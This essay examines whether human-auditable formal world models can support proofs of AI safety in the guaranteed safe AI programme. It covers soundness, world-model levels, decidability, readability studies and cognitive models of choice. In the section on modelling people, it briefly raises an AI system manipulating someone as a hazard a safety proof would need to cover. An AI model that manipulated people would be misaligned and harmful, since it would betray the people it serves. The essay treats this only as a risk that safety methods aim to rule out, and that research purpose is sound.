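# Can human-checkable formal models represent people, biology and adversaries well enough to prove safety?

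## What is an auditable world model, and why would anyone insist on one?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving, rather than only testing, that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and set out the plan its members share. The paper has seventeen authors, including the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, backs similar work through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme.

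A theorem about a factory or a hospital ward is proved about a mathematical description of the place, and it applies to the real one only as far as the description is right. A *world model* is a description of what may happen in the world after a given action or output of an AI system. It is *auditable* if human experts can read its assumptions, understand them and dispute them part by part. A file that a computer can check but no person can follow does not qualify. Much of the doubt about guaranteed safe AI is about whether anyone can build auditable models of the things that matter most, such as people, living bodies and opponents who want the system to fail.

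Developers today rely mostly on testing. They run an AI system on many inputs and ask skilled users to provoke it into misbehaving. This finds faults, but Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of what it can miss. If a self-driving car covers a million miles and its test driver never has to step in, the failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. However, human drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and the figure would then no longer hold. It depended on other drivers behaving as they did during the test, an assumption nobody had to write down.

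### The three parts

The plan consists of a world model, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of the effects people will accept. The verifier establishes how far the AI system meets that specification in the world the model describes.

Take a controller for the heater in a drying room that must stay below 50°C. Once a minute the controller reads the thermometer and switches the heater on or off. The specification is a single line: the temperature is always below 50. The world model might consist of three assumptions:

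- The thermometer is right.
- With the heater on, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees in a minute.
- With the heater off, the temperature does not rise.

Suppose the controller turns the heater on only when the reading is 45 or lower, and the room starts no hotter than 48. Then a short proof shows that the room never gets hotter than 48. If the temperature is 45 or lower, a minute of heating brings it to 48 at most. If it is above 45, the heater is off and the temperature does not rise. The same proof works when the controller is a large neural network, provided someone can show that the network never turns the heater on above 45. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI system was made and whether anyone understands how it works internally.

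This model gives a range for the temperature, with no probabilities attached to the values inside it. This is called *nondeterminism*. The model lists the possible behaviours without giving their likelihoods, so a proof must hold for every one. If the real heater adds between 1 and 2.5 degrees a minute, the model is also a *sound over-approximation*, because it allows everything the real room can do and a little more. The same idea applies to models that group many real states together, such as "warm" for everything from 40 to 45. Whenever the real system takes a step, the coarse description of the result must be one that the coarse model allowed.

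*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), a defence of the plan by one of its seventeen authors, relies heavily on the difference between soundness and precision. The claim that a temperature will stay under 50 degrees is sound if it is true, even though it doesn't give the exact temperature. A rival model of the drying room, in which the heater adds exactly 2 degrees a minute, is more precise and may be closer to the truth in an average minute, but it is unsound. An engineer who trusted it could let the controller heat the room from 47.9 degrees, expecting 49.9, and get 50.4. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A model in which the heater might add anything up to 60 degrees a minute is sound, but at ordinary temperatures no controller that ever used the heater would pass. A guarantee so loose that it permits no useful action is called *vacuous*.

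The formal definition in the 2024 paper makes room for both kinds of uncertainty, the kind with probabilities and the kind without. A world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

For each state in S and each action in A, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over the AI system's next observation (O) and the next state. The model is an ordinary probabilistic one if the set has one member, and otherwise leaves open which distribution is correct. The specification assigns each pair of AI policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or bounds that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range that people have agreed to permit, ideally after public deliberation. The range can allow some chance of failure. Ammann gives the example of a guarantee that some subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C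 while it operates.

People have to write all this in a *formalism*, a language with exact rules of meaning, or a computer couldn't check it. Differential equations, for example, describe rates of change. A Markov process gives the chance of each next state from the present state alone, and a hybrid automaton combines smooth change with sudden switching, as in a thermostat. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann lists these among other formalisms and argues against building in only one, because that would limit the range of applications too early.

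### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if someone succeeded in building it.

| Level | What plays the part of the world model | What people can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the assumptions lie hidden in the training data and the system's design | No stated assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions, but not the reasons for them |
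| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with machine help | The whole model, which domain experts audit in full |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | The physical laws and the link from them to the model |
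| 5 | Nothing; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

A *black-box model* is a learned model, usually a neural network, whose parameters a person cannot interpret. Level 1 is a black box. At level 2, a learned system generates causal models, which state what influences what and with what probability. These causal models may be readable, but people test the system that generates them against the scientific literature without reading it through. Full human audit begins at level 3.

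The two highest levels are less useful for most purposes than they look. Even perfect physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. Level 5 makes no assumptions about the world, so its guarantees must hold in every possible world, and hardly any that we care about do. No heater controller, for example, keeps every conceivable room below 50. A single system can mix levels, with much more rigour for its sensors than for its dealings with society. The scale ranks the levels by what they would offer if achieved, and a high rank is no evidence that anyone can achieve them.

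### Why people have to read it

A program of a few hundred lines can check a formal proof, so people don't have to follow the proof or understand the AI system. But the program can't catch mistakes in the model or the specification, so people have to check those themselves. The proof about the drying room is valid, yet the guarantee fails on the first afternoon when sun through a window warms the room with the heater off. A caretaker who read the third assumption would object to it at once.

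Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original ARIA thesis, draws the strictest conclusion from this. The model is the "root of trust" for the whole certificate, so teams of humans must audit it, and its language must suit human readers as well as formal methods. AI systems would help draft the models under expert supervision, because Dalrymple, citing Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" about the limits of built-in human knowledge, does not want experts to write everything by hand. The joint paper's milder proposal is that the model, or the relevant aspects of it, be either auditable or open to monitoring while the system runs. By 2026 the need for human auditing had become more pressing. Ammann writes in the newer thesis that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which are what humans need to examine carefully.

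Black boxes also pose a safety problem because many machine-learning methods produce models that are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to itself create such situations. Their other reason for wanting an auditable model is political. In other safety-critical industries, a developer must state the assumptions behind a risk figure, and a regulator or the public can then challenge them. A regulator faced with a black-box simulator could ask for more test results but would have no stated assumptions to challenge.

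### When the model has to include people

Many AI systems will deal with people, so their world models must cover human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it "seems dubious to presuppose" that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities. They add that in some cases there may be a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They propose using a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. They would treat other highly complex systems in the same way.

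Suppose a worker props open the door of the drying room whenever it is convenient. Nobody can predict when, so a nondeterministic model allows the door to be open or shut at any minute. If the air outside never gets above 40 degrees, an open door can only cool a room that is hotter than that, and the proof still holds with small changes. Now suppose the worker can also wheel in trolleys of hot bricks. If the model includes this, no heater setting can guarantee a temperature below 50. If the model omits it, the guarantee depends on workers never doing it. Nondeterminism was enough for the door because the weather limited the harm, whatever the worker did.

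It is much less clear what the model would include in place of the weather when the danger is that an AI system manipulates someone. One reader of the 2025 defence asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested treating people as safe from any hostile message shorter than N bits, but conceded that nobody knows a good value for N. Ammann does not claim that the approach covers such cases. It fits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It fits less well where outcomes depend on what individuals do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out, and Ammann does not consider it promising for making chatbots safe.

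Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes at length, has a more basic objection, which is that any guarantee will hold only for a severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representation of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which set a rover down on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none covering the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer running it. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect data complete enough to give a formal model its starting conditions.

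The defenders accept that the guarantees are about models. Ammann replies that a sound over-approximation can be imperfect and still support true statements about the real system, and that a bound, unlike an exact forecast, does not require complete starting data. A monitor can also compare incoming readings with the model and hand control to a more cautious backup when the two disagree. Martinez Suñe, a computer scientist on ARIA's programme team, adds that the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate, because the specification may be about probabilities of harm.

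Dalrymple and colleagues had responded to a related worry, that the world is too complex to model well enough. They called it "fully general", because every strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. The guarantee can also account for the probability that the model is wrong. If that probability is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and an ε of one in a million, the drying room gets a guarantee of about 99.86% for a day. With an ε of one in ten thousand, it falls to 87% for a day and 36% for a week.

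This shows that a guarantee about a model has some value, since a test result must also be extended to the real world. It does less to show that the models can be good enough. Someone has to estimate ε separately from the proof, which is feasible for a heater but much harder for a person whose habits change. The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must live in a world that one can model accurately. That may be true, but the AI system's own model could be a black box, and the argument gives no reason to expect a readable one.

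Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, commented under Ammann's defence that the claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible is "risible", and asked for a demonstration. ARIA's own demonstrations will now come mainly from cybersecurity, which largely requires modelling software and hardware. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, and attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure to model the wider world. The 2026 thesis still covers epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics, but Ammann notes that verification in those fields may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness, even though a consistent model can be false.

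We don't yet know how accurate a model of people, living systems or adversaries can become while humans can still audit it. That limit is the model's *expressiveness ceiling*. We also don't know whether sound bounds can compensate for a ceiling too low for exact prediction without forbidding nearly everything useful.

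## If a formal language can express any program, what limits auditable models?

A small neural network takes a list of numbers x and computes

y = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are tables of numbers set by training, and larger networks mostly repeat the same pattern many times. Anyone can type this formula into a probabilistic programming language, or any other formalism that can express any program, and the result is a world model with exact rules of meaning. A network with 5,000 parameters that predicts the temperature of the drying room would fit on a dozen pages. So if black-box models turn out to be more accurate than auditable ones, it can't be because the formalism is unable to express what the network computes.

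The dozen pages would be useless to an auditor, though, because nobody could say which assumption about the room parameter 3,112 encodes. Auditable models are limited by how much people can read, how much a verifier can decide, and how long an accurate description must be. These limits are separate, since some half-page models can't be verified by any general method, while some models that a computer verifies in seconds are far too long for anyone to read.

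### What people can read

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a model as *simulatable* if a person can look over the whole model and work out its output for a given input. A model too big to work through as a whole can still meet the less demanding standard of being *decomposable* if people can understand each part separately. Auditing a model part by part requires it to be at least decomposable.

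In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model that had either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants could also see the model's coefficients. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting figure. Participants who could see those numbers were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and those who could see all eight coefficients were the worst.

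The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and in the fourth, when a warning pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself.

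These participants were members of the public using a model, which is different from auditing one. The researchers, who understood the model and were looking for flaws, did something much closer to an audit. They chose the odd apartments because they could see from the coefficients that the model would assign an absurd value to extra bathrooms, and they remark that a black box would have made this much harder.

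Formal specifications are harder to read than a price formula. Signal temporal logic expresses rules about behaviour over time, such as "between seconds 10 and 20, stay at least two squares away from the guard". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found that none of 25 papers calling such rules interpretable had tested this on people. So they asked 62 people whether given sets of rules would guarantee that a robot won a game of capture the flag. The possible answers were that the robot always wins, that no plan satisfies the rules, or that some plan satisfies the rules and still loses. On average people got 45% right. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who answered "always wins" every time would have scored about 50%. When the rules allowed the robot to lose, most answers were wrong. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference, and familiarity with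 formal methods helped only a little. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets came to a paragraph at most, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

In *STL*, a follow-up with the same main title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. Before approving a set of rules, participants in two of the three groups had to draw three paths that obeyed the rules and won. Before rejecting one, they had to draw a path that obeyed the rules and lost. The 55 participants chose between only two answers this time, so guessing would give 50%. They averaged 65%. The groups that drew paths scored 66% and 67% and the control group 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Approving bad rules matters because, in the words of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted in the paper, "virtually all accidents involving software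 stem from unsafe requirements".

People in both studies had to foresee everything that a set of rules permits. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier works out most of this. An auditor of a world model has to judge whether each assumption is true, and a caretaker can judge "with the heater off, the temperature does not rise" without tracing any consequences. But noticing that the specification is missing an assumption or forbids the wrong thing is much more like the task people failed at.

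Trained readers do better but still miss errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) is a collection of programming problems with formal specifications. One of the paper's authors, who had experience with the proof language Lean, reviewed all 300 test problems by hand and found errors in 21. An attempt at a formal proof exposed an error in one more. Among 14 problems with errors in the specification itself, human review and proving both caught the fault in only 3, and careful reading alone would have missed some of the others.

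### What a verifier can decide

Most safety questions about a hybrid automaton, such as a model of a thermostat, are about *reachability*, or whether the system can ever get into a bad state. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second when the valve is in one position and rises by 1 to 3 when it is in the other. A verifier would have to determine whether the tank can ever overflow.

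Henzinger and colleagues give an algorithm that always answers correctly for models of this kind that obey two rules. One forbids comparing two variables that change at different rates. The other, a reset rule, requires the model to give a variable a fresh value whenever that variable's range of rates changes. If models may break either rule, reachability becomes *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for all of them.

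The proof shows that such models can simulate a computer. A machine with just two counters, which it can increase, decrease and compare with zero, can run any program if it has enough time. A hybrid automaton that is free of either rule can store the counters in its continuous variables and enter the bad state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm for reachability could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks running at the same speed, but allowing even one stopwatch, which can pause, makes it undecidable.

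A real water tank breaks the reset rule because its water level doesn't jump when someone turns the valve. The drying room breaks it too, because its temperature doesn't jump when the heater switches off. Yet the proof that the room stays below 50 degrees took only a few lines. Undecidability means that no single method works for every model in a class, but particular models may still be easy to verify.

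One way to make the general problem easier is to ask only about a limited period. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that this makes reachability decidable for models with fixed ranges of rates, even without the reset rule, as long as no rate is negative. Reachability is still undecidable for models with both rising and falling variables, so this result doesn't cover the tank.

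Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, limit both the time and the number of switches, and accept a small error. The user picks a margin δ, and the algorithm returns either "safe" or "δ-unsafe". "Safe" is exact. "δ-unsafe" means the system would reach a bad state under some shift of at most δ in the numbers in the model's formulas. If the limit is 50 degrees and the margin is 0.1, a heater controller that lets the room peak at 49.95 degrees might fail the check, but an engineer would probably accept that. The method covers almost any function that engineers use, including sines and the solutions of most differential equations, and their tool handled several highly nonlinear models from robotics and biomedicine.

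A decidable problem can still take far too long to solve for a large model. This is true of both readable models and black boxes, and using a coarser model often helps. Henzinger and colleagues point out that simple ranges of rates can conservatively approximate much more complicated motion. The verifier's limits are therefore a reason to make a model less precise, but they don't by themselves explain why people couldn't read an accurate one.

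### How long an accurate description must be

The most serious doubt about readability comes from the size of the models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines an AI system with broadly human abilities whose world model is a network of causes and probabilities instead of a neural network. It might have 10 million nodes and a billion connections, one of which is that node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with strength 0.16209. That connection might mean that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody would know, because the system worked out the nodes from raw data and no person named them.

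One person spending ten seconds on each connection would need about 1,400 working years to read a billion of them. A larger team could finish sooner, but Byrnes also expects the model to change several times a second as the system learns, so the audit would be out of date before it was done.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that even small models are less readable than they look. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he takes a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and so slippery. The diagram is clear only because of its labels, which the mathematics doesn't use. With different labels, much the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. If the labels were random strings, a reader would have to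 work out what each part corresponds to in the world, as researchers must when they look inside a neural network. Wentworth concludes that a node called "tree" is no easier to check than a neuron that seems to respond to trees.

Byrnes agrees with much of this but considers the title too strong. In a comment under the post, he argues that the formalism matters much less than the number of unlabelled parameters. In his example, a probabilistic program that needs 5 is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in any useful sense.

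Wentworth's argument is also weaker against models that people write than against learned ones. In the drying room, the label "temperature" is the modeler's claim that a particular variable tracks what a thermometer would show. Wentworth is right that the label doesn't prove this, and the claim may be false, for instance if the thermometer hangs next to the door. But an auditor can tell from the label what to measure. A learned node comes with no such claim, so someone has to guess its meaning before anyone can test it.

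Some learned models are long only because training found a clumsy solution. A neural network can learn to add hours on a clock face through a roundabout calculation with waves, while a programmer can write the same function in one readable line. Byrnes doubts that this example is typical, because the one-line program contains no learned numbers. He thinks it is more realistic to compare an image classifier that has 100 million weights with a Python program that has 5 million lines and a million meaningless variable names, which is somewhat better but still hopeless to audit.

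People already maintain symbolic models too big for any one person to understand, such as the Unity game engine, with its configurable physics, and the GLEAMviz simulator of epidemics. They can do so because people designed the parts and can understand each one separately. Byrnes answers that a model simple enough to interpret will be too simple for human-level intelligence. That seems plausible, but guaranteed safe AI needs a world model that covers whatever the specification is about, not one that is intelligent. For a drying room, that took three assumptions. The disagreement is about how much of the world a model has to cover for the specification to be useful.

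### Why noisy data can favour short models

How long a model has to be depends partly on how much there is to predict. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, a simple model will often match the best black box. Outcomes in these fields are noisy because they depend on things the data leave out. For example, whether someone commits another crime within two years may depend on whether they find a job.

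Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and someone flips 20% of the recorded outcomes at random. The model will then seem wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. The variance of its error, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Higher variance makes a model's score on its training data a worse guide to how it will do on new data. An analyst who tests on separate data will notice the gap between the training and test scores and move to a simpler class of models, such as decision trees with fewer levels.

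In the simpler class, a larger fraction of models comes close to the best one. Statisticians call these near-best models the *Rashomon set*. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is even simpler, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a model must exist. Semenova and colleagues found that the fraction of good models shrank across 19 datasets as the models became more complex. When they added noise to 12 datasets, the number of good decision trees tended to rise. They acknowledge that the evidence for this link is mostly experimental and that tight theoretical bounds are lacking.

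This is a real reply to Byrnes for some kinds of prediction, because it means a black box's size is poor evidence that the problem needed a long model. But the experiments measured average accuracy on tables of data with yes-or-no outcomes. If the best model of reoffending is wrong a quarter of the time, a readable model with the same accuracy is too, and a safety proof has to cover those cases. Noise also tends to make good models disagree more about individuals, so an auditor could approve one decision tree without knowing that an equally accurate one classifies many of the same patients differently. And what counts as noise depends on what people have measured, so a longer model may become more accurate than a short one once better data arrive.

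### Why a long proof is easier to trust than a long model

People trust some formal texts that are too long to read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25 and also passed computer checks.

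A reader can accept the result without reading either version, trusting only the statement, the definitions behind it and the checker. The one-sentence statement is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes how this statement and the zeta function were added to Mathlib. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), reviewers used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the version already in the library, not an easier one. They also found that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

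A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Leonardo de Moura (2025), Lean's original developer, points out that anyone who still has doubts can write their own checker. The second version of the proof is over 200 times shorter than the first, but readers have to trust the same things to accept either one.

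Even a short statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used AI agents to audit formal specifications for computer programs, and the agents flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications at least once as having bugs. In 48 of these, the flagged problem came from quirks of Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers, for example, stops at zero, so 50 − 70 equals 0. If someone specified the drying room with natural numbers and wrote "50 minus the temperature is at least 0", the condition would be true at 70 degrees, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

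The part that people must trust is much larger for a world model, because it includes every empirical assumption. Suppose a model of a hospital ward contains the line "this dose lowers blood pressure by at most 20 points in an hour". Lean can check what follows from that line, but not whether the line is true. If the true figure is 35, the patient is in danger even though the safety theorem is still valid. Lean also won't necessarily detect that two assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would then accept a proof that the ward is safe, whether or not it is.

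How much people have to take on trust depends on how many separate claims a model makes about the world, more than on its number of lines. A simulator of planetary orbits may have thousands of lines but depend on only a few physical laws and some measured masses. A proof checker can confirm that the rest follows from these, or that a coarse model allows everything a more detailed one does, but people have to check each claim about the world themselves. If a proof relies on three such claims, each 99.9% likely to be true and independent of the others, the probability that all three hold is 99.7%. With 1,000 claims it is 37%, and with 10,000 it is below one in 20,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real assumptions are not independent, some errors do no harm, and a claim that allows a wider range of values is more likely to be true.

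## Do auditable models predict human behaviour as well as learned ones?

Two people asked for the smallest sure payment they would prefer to an even chance of winning 100 francs might give different answers, such as 35 and 48. Any model given only the prize and the odds, whether readable or a black box, has to make the same prediction for both people, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. To judge a readable model fairly, we need to compare its error with the smallest error any model could achieve from the same information.

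Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, do this with a score they call *completeness*:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best possible error).

The naive error is the error of a simple rule that any sensible theory should beat. The best possible error is the lowest that any rule could achieve using the same information as the theory.

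One of their datasets contains 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who valued the same 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout. The researchers estimated the best possible error with a lookup table that predicts each lottery's average answer from a separate part of the data. The naive rule had a mean squared error of 103.81 and the table 65.58. Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known formula for choices under risk, had an error of 67.38, so it was (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95% complete. Expected utility theory, the older textbook account, was 11% complete.

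Prospect theory is easy to audit. One of its main ideas is that people don't take probabilities at face value. They treat a probability p as if it were

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ),

and the best fit to these data had δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525. With those numbers, a 5% chance counts as about 10% and a 50% chance as about 33%. A psychologist who doubted this would know what experiment to run. And no neural network that sees only the prizes and the odds could predict these answers much better.

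A theory can have high completeness and still make large errors. Prospect theory's predictions were typically off by about 8 units of money, and so were the lookup table's. If a naive rule has an error of 100 and the best possible rule has an error of 98, a theory with an error of 98.2 is 90% complete but barely more accurate than the naive rule.

Scores also vary a lot between tasks. Fudenberg and colleagues studied people's first moves in two-player games where each player picks one of three actions. In the cognitive hierarchy model, some players choose at random, others choose the best response to random players, and more sophisticated players respond to a mixture of less sophisticated ones. In one set of games, this model predicted the wrong action 49% of the time, compared with 41% for a lookup table and 66% for guessing, so it was 68% complete. It was 97% complete for games in which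 one action does much better than the others against a random opponent. The best theory of how people invent random sequences of coin flips captured only 24% of what was predictable.

### Theories that would fit almost anything

A theory can be nearly complete because it is right about people, or because it is flexible enough to fit whatever they did. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) separates the two by fitting theories to randomly generated patterns of behaviour that respect a few basic assumptions, such as that people prefer more money to less. A theory's *restrictiveness* is its error on each pattern divided by the error of a naive rule, averaged over all the patterns. A score of 0 means that the theory can fit every pattern, while a score close to 1 means that it fits most of them hardly better than the naive rule does.

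Prospect theory was not very restrictive, even in a version with only three parameters. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted most of the imaginary data badly and the real data much better, which is stronger evidence that it describes something specific about people. The number of parameters was a poor guide to how restrictive a model was. Another model of the same games had as many parameters as the cognitive hierarchy model but was more restrictive, and it also fitted the real data better.

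Approving a flexible formula settles very little in an audit, because most of what the model implies about people depends on its parameter values. Those parameters are usually set by fitting the model to the behaviour it is supposed to predict. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) tests how well three theories predict the values people put on lotteries when the parameters come from earlier research instead. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility theory kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only 3%. Prospect theory was still the best of the three overall.

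The 66% is more relevant to a safety proof than the 95%, because engineers have to choose the parameters before the AI system interacts with the people it will affect. Even this test is fairly easy, since the earlier research was also about decisions involving risk.

### What Centaur's success shows

In July 2025 a team of cognitive scientists presented Centaur, a black-box model of human choices, in *Nature*. They took an existing large language model and trained it further on experiments written out in ordinary language. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the data covered more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the task and what the participant has done so far.

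The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the others. It predicted their choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also did well when the team changed the story around a task or the task's structure, or used types of task that were not in the training data. Experts can read most of the models it beat, so this looks like strong evidence that such models have a low expressiveness ceiling.

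Some of Centaur's advantage, though, comes from using people's earlier choices to predict their next one. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* tested the model with different parts of its input removed. Centaur could beat specialised cognitive models even without any description of the task, while in other tasks it did poorly once the earlier choices were missing. Past choices are legitimate evidence, since someone who has pressed the left button six times may well press it again. But a readable model can also include a tendency to repeat choices by adding one parameter. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what researchers had left out of their models rather than a limit on what readable models can express.

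Nai Ding and Wei Liu of Zhejiang University found a more worrying problem when they replaced the instructions in multiple-choice tasks with "Please choose option A." Someone who followed the new instruction would always choose A, but Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct before the change. Ding and Liu tested only four tasks, and Live Science notes that they did not address Centaur's success with new participants and unfamiliar scenarios. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, thinks Ding and Liu have shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider research programme.

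This failure would be serious in a world model, because giving people new instructions is one of the most common things an AI system does. A model that has mainly learned how people continue a sequence of choices could score very well on ordinary data and still fail to predict how a new instruction changes their behaviour.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly argues that nobody has tested Centaur severely enough, that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways, and that successful prediction is not the same as explanation. Engineers need some reason to expect a model's predictions to hold in conditions nobody has tested, and an explanation can provide one.

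Centaur's developers also used it to improve a readable model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. A language model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers turned this rule into a program and compared it with Centaur on a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

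They then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In each, someone had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and was still easy to read. In this experiment, Centaur's large lead came from a mistake in the readable model that people could find and correct.

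### Searching for readable programs

Several teams have since automated much of this work. A language model writes short programs that predict a person's next choice, and a standard optimisation method fits each program's parameters to the data. The programs that predict best then go back to the language model as examples to improve on.

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, applied such a search to three species, including humans, doing a classic task in which they learn which options bring rewards. The resulting programs beat the best existing cognitive model for each species, even though researchers had already spent a lot of effort modelling this task by hand. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes DataDIVER, a method that selects programs for simplicity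 as well as fit. Its programs are short, and some of their new predictions held up in existing data. According to the paper, models written by hand fall short of the full richness of behaviour even in their own narrow domains. But that limit reflects what researchers had thought of so far, and auditable models may be able to capture a good deal more.

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) compared programs of this kind with Centaur directly. Across decision making, learning, planning and memory, the programs captured as much of the explainable variation in people's behaviour as Centaur did. All five researchers had worked on Centaur. The programs also matched or beat the best published model in each area, though in planning the difference was not statistically significant. For the experiment with expert ratings, a program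 with one parameter scored 39.4, against 52.0 for a published model with four (lower is again better).

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with a neural network. In the study, 411 people played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents whose play contained patterns that an attentive player could exploit. The researchers fitted a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, and tuned its settings extensively. They also searched for programs that predict human moves. The best program predicted them about as well as the network and much better than a leading model from behavioural game theory.

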